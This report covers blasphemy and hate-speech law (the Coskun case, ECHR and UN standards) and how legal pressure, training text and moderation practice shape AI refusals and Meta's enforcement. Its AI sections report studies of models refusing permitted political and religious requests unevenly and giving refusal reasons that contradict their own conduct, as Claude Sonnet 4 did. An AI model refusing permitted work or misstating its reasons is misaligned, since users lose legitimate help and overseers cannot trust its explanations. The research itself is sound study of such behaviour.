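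Prosecutors charged Coskun with disorderly behaviour in the presence of someone likely to suffer harassment, alarm or distress, under section 5 of the Public Order Act 1986. They also alleged that he was motivated by hostility towards Muslims, which raises the maximum fine from £1,000 to £2,500. A magistrates' court convicted him in June 2025, but Southwark Crown Court reheard the case and acquitted him in October.

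In *Rex v Hamit Coskun* (2025), Southwark Crown Court began from the principle that English law has no offence of blasphemy. It explained that the criminal law protects people but does not exist to stop them being upset, "even grievously upset". Parliament had also removed the word "insulting" from section 5 in 2013, so an insult was no longer enough for a conviction.

The Crown Court gave seven reasons for the acquittal. Coskun had not aimed his protest at any individual. He had chosen a consulate, a recognised place for political protest that was likely to be secure. He protested alone, in daylight, for only two or three minutes. Passers-by did not seem alarmed. The attackers' behaviour showed anger, which is different from harassment, alarm or distress.

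The Director of Public Prosecutions appealed to the High Court, where his lawyer argued that the violent reaction was the best evidence of how people were likely to respond. If courts generally accepted that argument, burning a religion's holy book would be more likely to break the law when the religion had violent defenders. Judges Warby and Obi dismissed the appeal in February 2026 (*DPP v Coskun*), holding that the Crown Court had considered relevant factors and could rationally reach its conclusions. They also noted the need to avoid making a protester a criminal because of how determined opponents respond.

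The High Court's ruling is narrower than some reactions suggested. It decided only that the Crown Court had been entitled to find that Coskun had not been disorderly. It did not rehear the evidence or decide that question for itself. Since the test was whether the Crown Court's decision was rational, another court might lawfully reach a different verdict on similar facts.

Warby and Obi stressed that whether burning a holy book is lawful depends on context, and the prosecution denied asking for a rule that such burnings are always criminal. The Crown Court had suggested that a protest outside a home or place of worship could easily cause alarm. The charge did not allege "threatening or abusive" behaviour, so neither court ruled on whether Coskun's conduct met that description.

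The Crown Court also left two other questions undecided. One was whether Coskun's conduct was reasonable, which would have been a defence. The High Court remarked that disorderly conduct likely to cause distress can still be reasonable, but did not apply this to his case. The other was whether he was hostile to Muslims or only to Islam, a distinction his lawyer asked the Crown Court to respect. Prosecutors pointed to his police interview, in which he had spoken of Muslims committing rapes and of them coming to a country, breeding and harming it.

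Hostility to a religious group can make another offence more serious, but it is not a crime by itself. The definition of a religious group includes people with no religious belief, so the law also protects atheists from crimes motivated by hostility to them.

After the ruling, the Crown Prosecution Service said it would not take the case further. Its spokesperson told reporters that "burning a religious text on its own is not a criminal offence", according to Brussels Signal's *UK Quran burner wins landmark blasphemy case* (2026).

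### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether countries have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. When it accepts a conviction for insulting religion, it allows that country's law but does not require other countries to pass a similar one. It also gives national authorities wide freedom on religious matters, since they know local conditions better.

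In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights voted six to three to accept Austria's seizure of a film that showed God as senile and Jesus as feeble-minded. An Innsbruck cinema had planned to show it to paying adults who had been warned about its content. The court held that Austria could protect believers from gratuitous insults to their religious feelings, and it gave weight to the fact that most people in the region were Catholic. This reasoning favours the majority religion, because a film that offends a small faith is less likely to offend most people in a region.

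Two years later, in *Wingrove v. United Kingdom*, the court accepted Britain's refusal to license a short film about the visions of a Catholic saint. It recognised that English blasphemy law protected only Christianity, but held that this did not make the law's aim illegitimate in this case. A person restricted by a blasphemy law may therefore lose a challenge to it even if the law does not protect other religions.

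*E.S. v. Austria* (2018) concerned a minority religion. A speaker at seminars in Vienna had suggested that Muhammad had paedophilic tendencies, referring to accounts of his marriage to Aisha when she was a child. An Austrian court fined the speaker 480 euros for disparaging a religious figure, and the European court unanimously accepted the conviction. It agreed with the Austrian courts that she had made an abusive attack without enough factual basis, rather than contributing to a serious debate. It also agreed that such an attack could stir up prejudice and endanger religious peace.

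The court had already allowed Austria to protect Catholics in the earlier case, so critics oversimplified when they described the later judgment as a blasphemy ruling in favour of Islam. But the later judgment did blur the line between a religion and its followers, because it treated an accusation about Muhammad as a possible cause of intolerance towards living Muslims.

The court reached the opposite result in *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022). Dorota Rabczewska, a pop singer known as Doda, had said in an interview that the Bible's authors were drunk on wine and smoking weed. Polish courts fined her 5,000 zlotys for offending religious feelings. The European court found, by six votes to one, that the fine violated her freedom of expression, because the Polish courts had not shown that her remarks were an improper or abusive attack, or that they were likely to stir up hatred or disturb religious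 peace.

In the last two cases, either the court protected criticism of Christianity that it would not protect if aimed at Islam, or it applied the same test to different facts. The judgments better support the second reading, because in both the court considered abuse and religious peace. But those terms are vague and leave judges a lot of discretion. Rabczewska's joke about drunken authors had no better factual basis than the accusation in Vienna, and neither speaker called for any action against believers, so it is understandable that people who compare the outcomes suspect a double standard.

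### The international standard

The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, concluded in General Comment 34 (2011) that blasphemy laws and other bans on showing disrespect for a religion are incompatible with the Covenant. The exception is speech covered by Article 20(2), which requires countries to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

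Even where that exception applies, a law may not favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers, and a country may not use such laws to punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine. Pakistan's section 295-C fails this standard because it punishes insult and protects only one religion. India's section 299 is neutral between religions, but it still punishes insults that do not incite anyone. The committee also rejects general bans on mistaken opinions about history, so a Holocaust denial law is easier to defend if it requires incitement. The comment is an authoritative interpretation of the Covenant but does not bind courts.

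The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted in 2012, sets out six factors for deciding when speech is serious enough to count as criminal incitement:

| Factor | What a court should consider |
|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions, including recent violence or conflict |
| Speaker | The speaker's position and influence over the audience |
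| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite people against the group, not merely spoke carelessly |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words were, and their style |
| Extent | How public the speech was and how many people it reached |
| Likelihood | How probable and how imminent the resulting harm was |

None of the Rabat test's factors depends on which group is the target, but they can still produce different results for identical words. Suppose a popular politician tells a crowd to drive a religious minority out of town, a week after arsonists burned the minority's shops. The context, speaker and likelihood of harm all point towards incitement. If an unknown person posts the same sentence about a group that faces no local hostility, and nobody reads it, a court would probably not convict. The test considers the likelihood of harm to the targeted group, not of attacks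 by its members on the speaker, so it avoids rewarding groups for reacting violently to an insult.

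## How legal and political pressure reaches AI models

There are three ways a law against insulting a religion could make a chatbot refuse more requests about that religion. A government could order the company to block certain content. A company could avoid the content everywhere, to avoid trouble in the strictest countries where it does business. Or a model could learn the restriction from text written under such laws, without anyone at the company choosing it. Most of the evidence concerns criticism of governments, so it is only indirect evidence about religion.

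### Orders from a government

Turkey has taken legal action against a chatbot's remarks about religion. In July 2025, when xAI's instructions encouraged Grok to be politically incorrect, users got it to write vulgar posts about political and religious figures. Ankara's chief prosecutor went to court over "offensive statements regarding Atatürk, our President, and our Prophet" (Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*). On 9 July the court blocked about 50 of Grok's posts. The authorities cited laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison, and a minister said Turkey would block Grok entirely if necessary (Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025)).

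X deleted some of the posts and hid others only from users in Turkey. A later court order covered Grok's whole X account, but X had not enforced it when Bianet published *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*. The July order dealt with posts Grok had already published, so it is not evidence that Turkey changed the model. xAI tightened Grok's behaviour that month, but it was also dealing with the posts praising Hitler.

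Government orders can affect both a model's training data and its content filters. China, for example, regulates models before companies release them. Rules issued in 2023 require companies to uphold "core socialist values", pass a security assessment, and prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. In 2025 the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

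To see whether Chinese models behave differently, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually 100 times each. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
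| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

Some Chinese models also gave false answers, a kind of censorship that a count of refusals would miss. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu checked two other explanations for the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If the cause were Chinese technology or Chinese users' tastes, the gap should also appear on uncontroversial topics, but it was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive ones. If the cause were censored Chinese text in the training data, Chinese models should behave much more like American ones when answering in English. They refused less in English than in Chinese, but that difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Neither check is decisive. Censors mostly remove text on sensitive topics, so censored training data could also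 explain why the gap was smaller on other topics. A model can also carry what it learned in one language into another, so censored Chinese text could still affect its answers in English.

ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. It also had academic origins, which may explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals, though that explanation fits the results well.

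A little evidence suggests that these restrictions extend to religion. Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek's online service refused or hedged on religious items about China much more often than the same model did when run on their own computers. A filter or something else in the online service probably added to the refusals. However, these items treated religion as a political subject in China and did not compare insults to different faiths.

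### Caution across every market

A company may restrict a model without receiving an order if it expects the content to cause trouble. Suppose that writing a joke is worth one cent to the company in goodwill, and that a legal dispute would cost it $10 million. If one joke in 100 million about group A leads to a dispute, and one in 10 billion about group B, the expected costs are

Group A: $10,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10 cents per joke

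Group B: $10,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 0.1 cents per joke

The company would save money by refusing the joke about A and writing the one about B, whatever it thought of either group.

Companies cannot easily predict what will cause a dispute. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, reports that Turkish authorities arrested magazine staff over a cartoon that allegedly showed Muhammad. The magazine said the character was a fictional victim of Israeli bombing who had a very common name. According to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*, a Turkish minister also accused Spotify of insulting the public's beliefs through its playlists, and Spotify considered leaving the country.

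But a company can often satisfy a strict country without restricting everyone else, as X did by hiding posts only in Turkey. OpenAI plans something similar. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that the company was working on a version for the United Arab Emirates government that might include speech restrictions. The ordinary ChatGPT would still be available there, with changes where Emirati law prohibits content. OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) to tell ChatGPT users when it leaves something out for legal reasons, and why.

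Restrictions meant for one country can reach users elsewhere if a model guesses their country incorrectly. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the language of a question influences which country's institutions a chatbot assumes the user means. Someone writing in Turkish from Berlin might therefore get an answer suited to Turkey. The study covered topics such as taxes and healthcare, so it is unknown whether language affects refusals in the same way.

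### The Oversight Board's test

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models follow restrictive laws abroad. The Board rules on disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through a trust that Meta does not control.

In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies. It compared five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place it chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general, and made seven requests about each: a protest flyer, a satirical poem, three yes-or-no opinions and two texts involving violence. It sent each request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, with the optional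 content filters turned off. Excluding technical failures, it received 13,524 replies.

The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticising the restrictive governments and 14% of those criticising the permissive ones. The user was in neither group of countries, and nothing in Australian law would explain the difference. When asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of requests for both groups. They refused nearly all requests involving violence, whichever government the requests concerned.

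The average hides large differences between models. The Board gives these refusal rates for flyers and poems:

| Model | Permissive governments | Restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

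These differences make fear of foreign law alone a less likely explanation. Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of 29 points and Gemini 3 Flash had none, though Google faces the same laws for both. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and poem, including those about Turkey's leaders, despite the Turkish court's action against Grok the year before.

Refusals across countries do not closely follow the law either. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and Anthropic's models had the highest rates for Taiwan. Taiwan's dispute with China may make it seem a sensitive subject.

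Other studies have found different patterns. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested several open models on politically sensitive content and concluded that each model's refusals did not differ by country. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), two Russian models refused most often about Russian-born political figures, while Gemini with its safety filters refused most about people from the United States and other developed countries. American law strongly protects political criticism, so it does not explain Gemini's result. Google may have been more cautious about politicians its main customers argue about.

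### Why a model's stated reason is weak evidence

Some models in the Oversight Board's test cited the law as a reason for refusing. Asked for a flyer against Thailand's king, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not criticise him or violate *lèse-majesté* laws, which punish insults to a monarch. The model may have learned from its training text to associate the king with these laws and then produced a plausible reason, so its reply isn't conclusive evidence of legal influence.

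Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour contradicted the reasons it gave for refusing requests. It refused all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince on the grounds that it could not criticise him "or any other specific political leader", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Its stated reason for refusing a flyer against Erdoğan was that the rule applied to any politician in any country. The Board could find no sign of such a rule.

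The Board warns that models' explanations of why they refused are not reliable. Its study also cannot identify the cause, because it examined only the models' replies and not how companies had trained them. The Board suggests that the cause could be bias in the training text, later training, deliberate restrictions or some combination of these.

The same caution applies to religion. In one reply collected by Li and colleagues, an older Claude model declined to write an email promoting atheism, saying it did not encourage "particular religious or non-religious beliefs". The rule is even-handed as worded, but testing whether Claude followed it would require matched requests for emails promoting Christianity, Islam and other faiths.

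Researchers can still count the reasons stated in refusals, provided they don't treat them as causes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) has a category for refusals that mention legal risk. The category covers defamation, copyright and classified information, with no mention of blasphemy.

### Learning restrictions from text

A government that controls what people publish can influence a model it has never regulated. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for passages that matched news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.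 Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites from the data would leave most of the material.

Waight and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on more of this text. After it had trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. They also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, and found that commercial models answering in those languages were more favourable to governments that controlled the media more tightly.

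The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, according to ABC News. State media's influence on the models may not be fading, though. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media more often than the models in the original study did.

This evidence concerns warmth rather than refusals. Waight and colleagues think other large institutions, including religious denominations, could influence models in the same way, but did not test this. A similar process could produce refusals if a model's training data contains many warnings against insulting a ruler or a prophet and few actual insults. This could happen in English too, through travel advice and news reports about prosecutions.

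### From rulers to religions

No published study appears to have tested whether blasphemy laws affect how often models refuse requests about different religions. Results on political leaders may not apply to religious groups, because a flyer against a king attacks one powerful person, while a joke about Muslims concerns more than a billion people, most of whom have no power over the law. A joke about Muhammad is more like the flyer, because some countries ban insulting him, much as Thailand bans insulting its king.

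The evidence on religion fits the legal explanation poorly. The countries that can impose death for blasphemy all have Muslim majorities, so if companies were responding to these laws, their models would protect Islam most. Yet Khorramrouz and Levy found that models refused hostile requests about Jews at least as often as those about Muslims. Laws against hatred and Holocaust denial might help explain that result. But India is a huge market and punishes deliberate insults to any religion, and ChatGPT still joked about Krishna, Vishnu and Shiva in a test by Religion Dispatches.

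Legal pressure could still contribute to refusals about Muhammad in particular.

### American pressure for neutrality

The United States government has pushed companies to remove some differences in how their models treat groups. *Executive Order 14319*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of its complaints is that a model refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races.

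The order mentions race and sex but not religion. It bars developers from "intentionally" building in ideological judgments, so an unintended gap might not break the rule. It allows intentional judgments if users ask for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks its contract and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

The Office of Management and Budget gave agencies detailed instructions in December. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires contract terms on neutrality and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask companies for the results of bias tests, including tests with pairs of prompts on political topics, and for details of any changes they made to comply with foreign regulation. If agencies published those details, outsiders could check whether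 foreign law had altered a model. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets companies evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for other agencies, proposed going further. Under its March 2026 draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies (Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*, 2026). A revised draft in June strengthened the neutrality duty by requiring contractors to ensure that a system complied, not just make commercial efforts to do so (Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). That version was still open for comment in mid-June (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

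These rules apply to government purchases, not to the public versions of ChatGPT or Claude. A company may still prefer to change its model for all customers rather than maintain a separate version for the government. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias within four months of the order, but the timing alone does not show that the order prompted them.

### Who is liable for generated text

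A user who asks a chatbot for an insult and publishes it could face legal action, as could the business whose product generated it, the model's developer, and the platform where it appeared. China's rules place duties on the company providing the service. In Turkey, a court blocked posts that Grok had made under its own account.

Developers try to pass some of the risk to users. The Oversight Board notes that many of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tell users not to break local laws. Such terms may help a company in a dispute with a customer, but they do not bind a foreign prosecutor.

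In the United States, Section 230 protects websites from most legal claims over what other people post, but it may not protect a company from claims over text its own model wrote. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold companies accountable for the harm such text causes.

Even if courts agreed, a company would not become liable for every offensive joke. American law generally protects mockery of a religion or its followers, and an ordinary defamation claim requires a false statement about an identifiable person or a small group. Greater liability would give companies a strong reason to stop models inventing crimes about real people, but little reason to make them refuse a joke about Muslims while writing one about Christians.

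### Threats of violence

A company might also make its model refuse because it fears an attack on its staff or users. This incentive is separate from the law and can be stronger where the content is legal. In 2009 Yale University Press removed images of Muhammad from a scholarly book about the Danish cartoon dispute because it feared violence, although American law allowed it to print them. In the earlier calculation, the harm from an attack would have the same effect as the cost of a lawsuit, and a company would have even more reason to avoid an attack.

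There is no good public evidence that fear of violence shapes AI companies' decisions, though companies would have reasons not to say so if it did. This fear could help explain refusals to mock Muhammad, but it doesn't explain the wider gaps in the joke tests well, since nobody expects poor or disabled people to attack a company over a joke.

A model could also learn from its training text that some criticism endangers the person who makes it. In the Oversight Board's test, "risk" appeared in 57% of models' explanations for answering that there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Stated reasons are weak evidence, but these are consistent with models having learned this. A model trained on accounts of attacks on cartoonists and novelists might treat a joke about Muhammad as dangerous for the user, even if its developer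 had never considered such jokes.

Refusing requests for fear of an attack would favour the group with the most violent defenders. Germany's public peace condition can have the same effect. Such refusals would also deny peaceful members of that group the joke or criticism they asked for.

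## What social media moderation shows

Facebook tried for years to apply the same hate speech rules to every race and religion, but it still treated groups unequally. Journalists and outside reviewers have seen enough of its internal documents to work out some of the reasons, which is rarely possible with AI companies. The reasons include how Facebook defined a group, which insults its software could detect, and which languages the software covered. In 2025 its parent company, Meta, also wrote some unequal treatment into the rules.

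### Why Facebook protected white men but not black children

Angwin and Grassegger (2017), in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, described documents that Facebook used to train the people who review posts. One slide had a question about which group the company protected from hate speech (female drivers, black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

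Facebook had a list of protected traits: race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. Reviewers had to break the description of a group into its traits. If every trait was on the list, they deleted slurs, curses and calls for violence against the group. If even one trait was missing from the list, the group counted as a "subset" and users could say much more about it. Age was not on the list, as ProPublica explained in a later report. The table applies the rule to the groups on the slide and to three others:

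| Group | Traits | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| White men | Race and sex | Yes |
| Black men | Race and sex | Yes |
| White children | Race and age | No |
| Black children | Race and age | No |
| Female drivers | Sex and driving | No |
| Radicalised Muslims | Religion and extremism | No |

The rule was neutral about race, because swapping "black" for "white" never changed the outcome. The slide makes the rule look racially biased because it compares men of one race with children of another. But the rule absurdly required reviewers to delete an attack on all black people and leave up the same attack on black children. Angwin and Grassegger's source said Facebook had left subsets unprotected because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive.

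The rule could still favour some races and religions in practice, depending on how people word their attacks. Clay Higgins, an American congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left his post up because it named only a subset. Didi Delgado, a Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook deleted the post and disabled her account for seven days. If people usually add a word like "radical" or "immigrant" when they attack Muslims, but attack white people without one, a neutral rule will protect white people more. The documents do not show how often this happened.

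Meta has since changed the rule. Its current policy, *Hateful conduct*, protects age when someone mentions it together with a listed trait, so it now covers black children. The policy's strictest section still excludes groups described as having committed violent crimes and groups that make up less than half of a larger group.

AI models seem to combine traits differently from Facebook's definition. In Khorramrouz and Levy's tests, naming one well-protected group was usually enough to keep the refusal rate high, whatever other trait was named with it. An AI company that copied Facebook's definition into its policy might therefore get quite different results.

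### How Facebook changed enforcement without changing the rule

In mid-2019 Facebook began letting software delete hate speech before a person reviewed it. The software treated contempt for white people the same as contempt for any other group. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) describes an internal chart from June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. The chart showed that two of the three derogatory terms the software removed most often were insults to white people.

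The Washington Post later reported that, according to an internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or called them inferior. That figure alone does not show that the software was stricter about attacks on these groups. If users post a million mild insults about men and 100,000 severe attacks on minorities, and the software catches half of each, about 91% of its deletions will be insults about men.

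Other evidence does suggest that the software was worse at finding severe attacks. Facebook's researchers found that it consistently missed the most derogatory racist posts. One reason was that Facebook did not let the software delete many slurs automatically, since it could not easily distinguish hostile uses from friendly ones within a community. It was better at catching common phrases such as "men are pigs".

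The researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. In December 2019 they proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats of violence against anyone, and users could still report other posts.

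Executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. The Washington Post's sources said the executives feared criticism for protecting a few groups and leaving out others, such as women and Mexicans. A document prepared for Joel Kaplan, the head of global public policy, also warned that "conservative partners" might object. Facebook's spokesman said the full plan would have reduced automatic removals of some hate speech, including statements that women are inferior.

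The executives did approve one part of the plan. Facebook reclassified contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans as "low-sensitivity", and its software stopped deleting them automatically. This meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Such comments still broke the rules, and users could still report them.

After this change, Facebook's software could delete a contemptuous comment about Black people at once, while the same comment about white people might stay up until someone reported it. Facebook's policy had not changed, so nobody could have discovered this by reading it. An AI company could similarly change which refusals it rewards in training without changing its published rules.

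### Arabic and Hebrew during the May 2021 conflict

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict in which Hamas fired rockets and Israel carried out airstrikes. Palestinians complained that Meta's platforms were suppressing their posts. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy, which published its findings in September 2022.

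After adjusting for the number of speakers, BSR found more *over-enforcement* by Meta (wrongly removing posts or penalising accounts) in Arabic. It found more *under-enforcement* (leaving up posts that broke Meta's rules) in Hebrew. Both errors occurred in both languages. For example, Meta wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts and failed to remove some posts praising Hamas or inciting violence against Israelis.

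A major cause was that Meta had a classifier (a program that flags posts likely to break the rules) for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one for Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the conflict. An invented example shows how a missing classifier can cause both kinds of error. Suppose users write 10,000 posts in each language, and 500 in each break the rules. A classifier finds 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 2% of the other posts. User reports alone find 20% and wrongly flag 0.2%.

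| | With a classifier | With user reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 400 | 100 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless posts removed | 190 | 19 |

Users of the language with a classifier have ten times as many harmless posts removed, while users of the language without one see four times as many posts that should have been removed, so both groups could reasonably complain.

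The Arabic classifier was probably also less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. BSR noted that Palestinian posts may have gone to reviewers who did not understand the dialect well. Since the classifier learned from reviewers' decisions, it probably learned their mistakes too.

Lists of banned organisations added to the imbalance. Meta bans praise of designated terrorist groups, partly because of American law, and BSR found that governments' lists focus disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim. Hamas is on the American list, and Meta made no exception for praise of what it did as the government of Gaza. Palestinians could therefore break the rule by discussing ordinary politics, and the penalties were especially heavy. In another case, a contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after copying terms from an American government list that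 included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The block hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results.

BSR found no evidence that Meta or its staff meant to disadvantage anyone because of their race, nationality or religion, and called the result "unintentional bias". The direction of the difference between Arabic and Hebrew is better supported than its size, because BSR had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules, and Meta had no measure of the posts it failed to remove.

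In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024, it has sent Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. But it decided not to track hate speech by which characteristic it attacks, citing limited resources. Without that data, it is hard to check whether Meta removes attacks on Jews and attacks on Muslims equally well.

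### The rules Meta loosened in 2025

When Meta rewrote its rules in January 2025, it deleted a statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion", according to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025). Some of the new permissions apply to every group. For example, users may now say that they hate or dislike people of a particular race or religion.

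Other permissions apply to particular characteristics. Users may call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, but not because of their religion or race. They may argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and may argue the same about gay people on religious grounds. The rules protect immigrants only from the most severe attacks. This weaker protection predates 2025, as Facebook created a less protected category for migrants after Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe.

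The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) described training materials that marked example posts as "allow" or "remove". The table sets some of them side by side:

| Allow | Remove |
|---|---|
| Migrants are "no better than vomit" | Muslims "make me want to throw up" |
| Trans people are "mentally ill" | Lesbians are "so stupid" |
| Mexican immigrants are "trash" | Christian men are "totally useless" |
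| Japanese people are "all Yakuza" (gangsters) | Black people are "all drug dealers" |

The weaker protection for immigrants helps explain the first and third rows, and the exception for gender explains the second. The published rules do not clearly explain the last row, since they ban accusing any protected group of crime. The materials also contained at least one error. They marked an insult to a transgender teenager as allowed, but Meta told The Intercept after the article appeared that it had meant to forbid it. Moderators trained on such examples could easily apply the rules inconsistently, and so could a model.

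Meta said it was lifting restrictions on subjects of frequent political debate, and that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies moderation, told The Intercept that calling the new rules more neutral was "a farce and a lie". Fortune (2025) reported that recent elections helped prompt the change.

Meta's reason does not obviously apply only to gender and sexuality, because people also argue about Islam in politics. Meta could reply that users can already argue about a religion by attacking its beliefs, since Meta's rules generally protect people rather than ideas. Meta may remove an attack on a belief only if the attack is likely to contribute to imminent harm, intimidation or discrimination against believers, which Meta judges partly by recent violence and current tensions.

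### What users' reports can and cannot prove

Many users believe that platforms remove posts from people like them more often. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 Americans whether a site had taken down their content or entire account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

| Group | Content removed | Account removed |
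|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |

Black participants were also more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16% versus 10%), but the difference in lost content was not statistically significant.

These figures do not prove unequal enforcement. People were more likely to answer yes if they posted more, if sites removed a larger share of their posts, or if they objected to more of the removals. Sites could also remove a larger share of one group's posts because that group broke the rules more often. Volunteer moderators, not the sites themselves, apparently made some of the removals.

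A second survey suggests that the groups lost different kinds of content. Among conservative participants, 20% described having plainly false content removed, compared with 3% of both transgender and Black participants. Among transgender participants, 21% had posts removed as "adult" content even though the posts seemed to follow the rules. Black participants more often lost posts about racism. Haimson and colleagues concluded that removals from conservatives were mostly correct and that many of the other removals were mistaken or debatable.

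That conclusion is plausible but depends on participants' descriptions, because the researchers could not see most of what the sites had removed. The researchers also had to judge which posts broke the rules, and they disclosed that they were all politically liberal. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) point out in *(In)visible moderation* that moderation is largely invisible, which makes bias hard to assess. Chatbots are easier to test because anyone can send them matched prompts.

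### What carries over to AI models

The Arabic and Hebrew case suggests that AI companies should measure errors separately in each language. A developer that corrects over-refusal mainly in English could leave a model too strict in one language and too lax in another. GPT-5.2 refused some English prompts but none of their Swahili equivalents, which shows that refusals can differ by language, though the cause may be different.

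Content filters for AI models can also reuse lists of groups and banned terms from social media moderation. A filter that blocks the name of an armed group might block a question about a mosque with a similar name. A list can also reflect a government's priorities, and the company using it may not have considered how they affect each religion.

Public pressure can change who gets protection, and not always in the same direction. Facebook's 2020 change followed criticism from civil rights groups and a boycott by advertisers. The 2025 revision came after elections that strengthened conservatives. Leslie Mac, an activist whose account Facebook restored after press coverage, told Angwin and Grassegger that "if you get publicity, they clean it right up". AI companies face similar incentives, so they may fix a refusal gap that gets media attention and leave less publicized ones in place.

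### Hosting speech and writing it

A platform decides whether to leave up something a user has written, while a chatbot writes the text itself. American law may therefore give the chatbot's developer less protection from legal claims, and readers may take a chatbot's insult as the company's own work. These are good reasons for an AI company to refuse some text that a platform would leave up. They support a stricter rule for every group, but not a stricter rule for jokes about one religion than about another.

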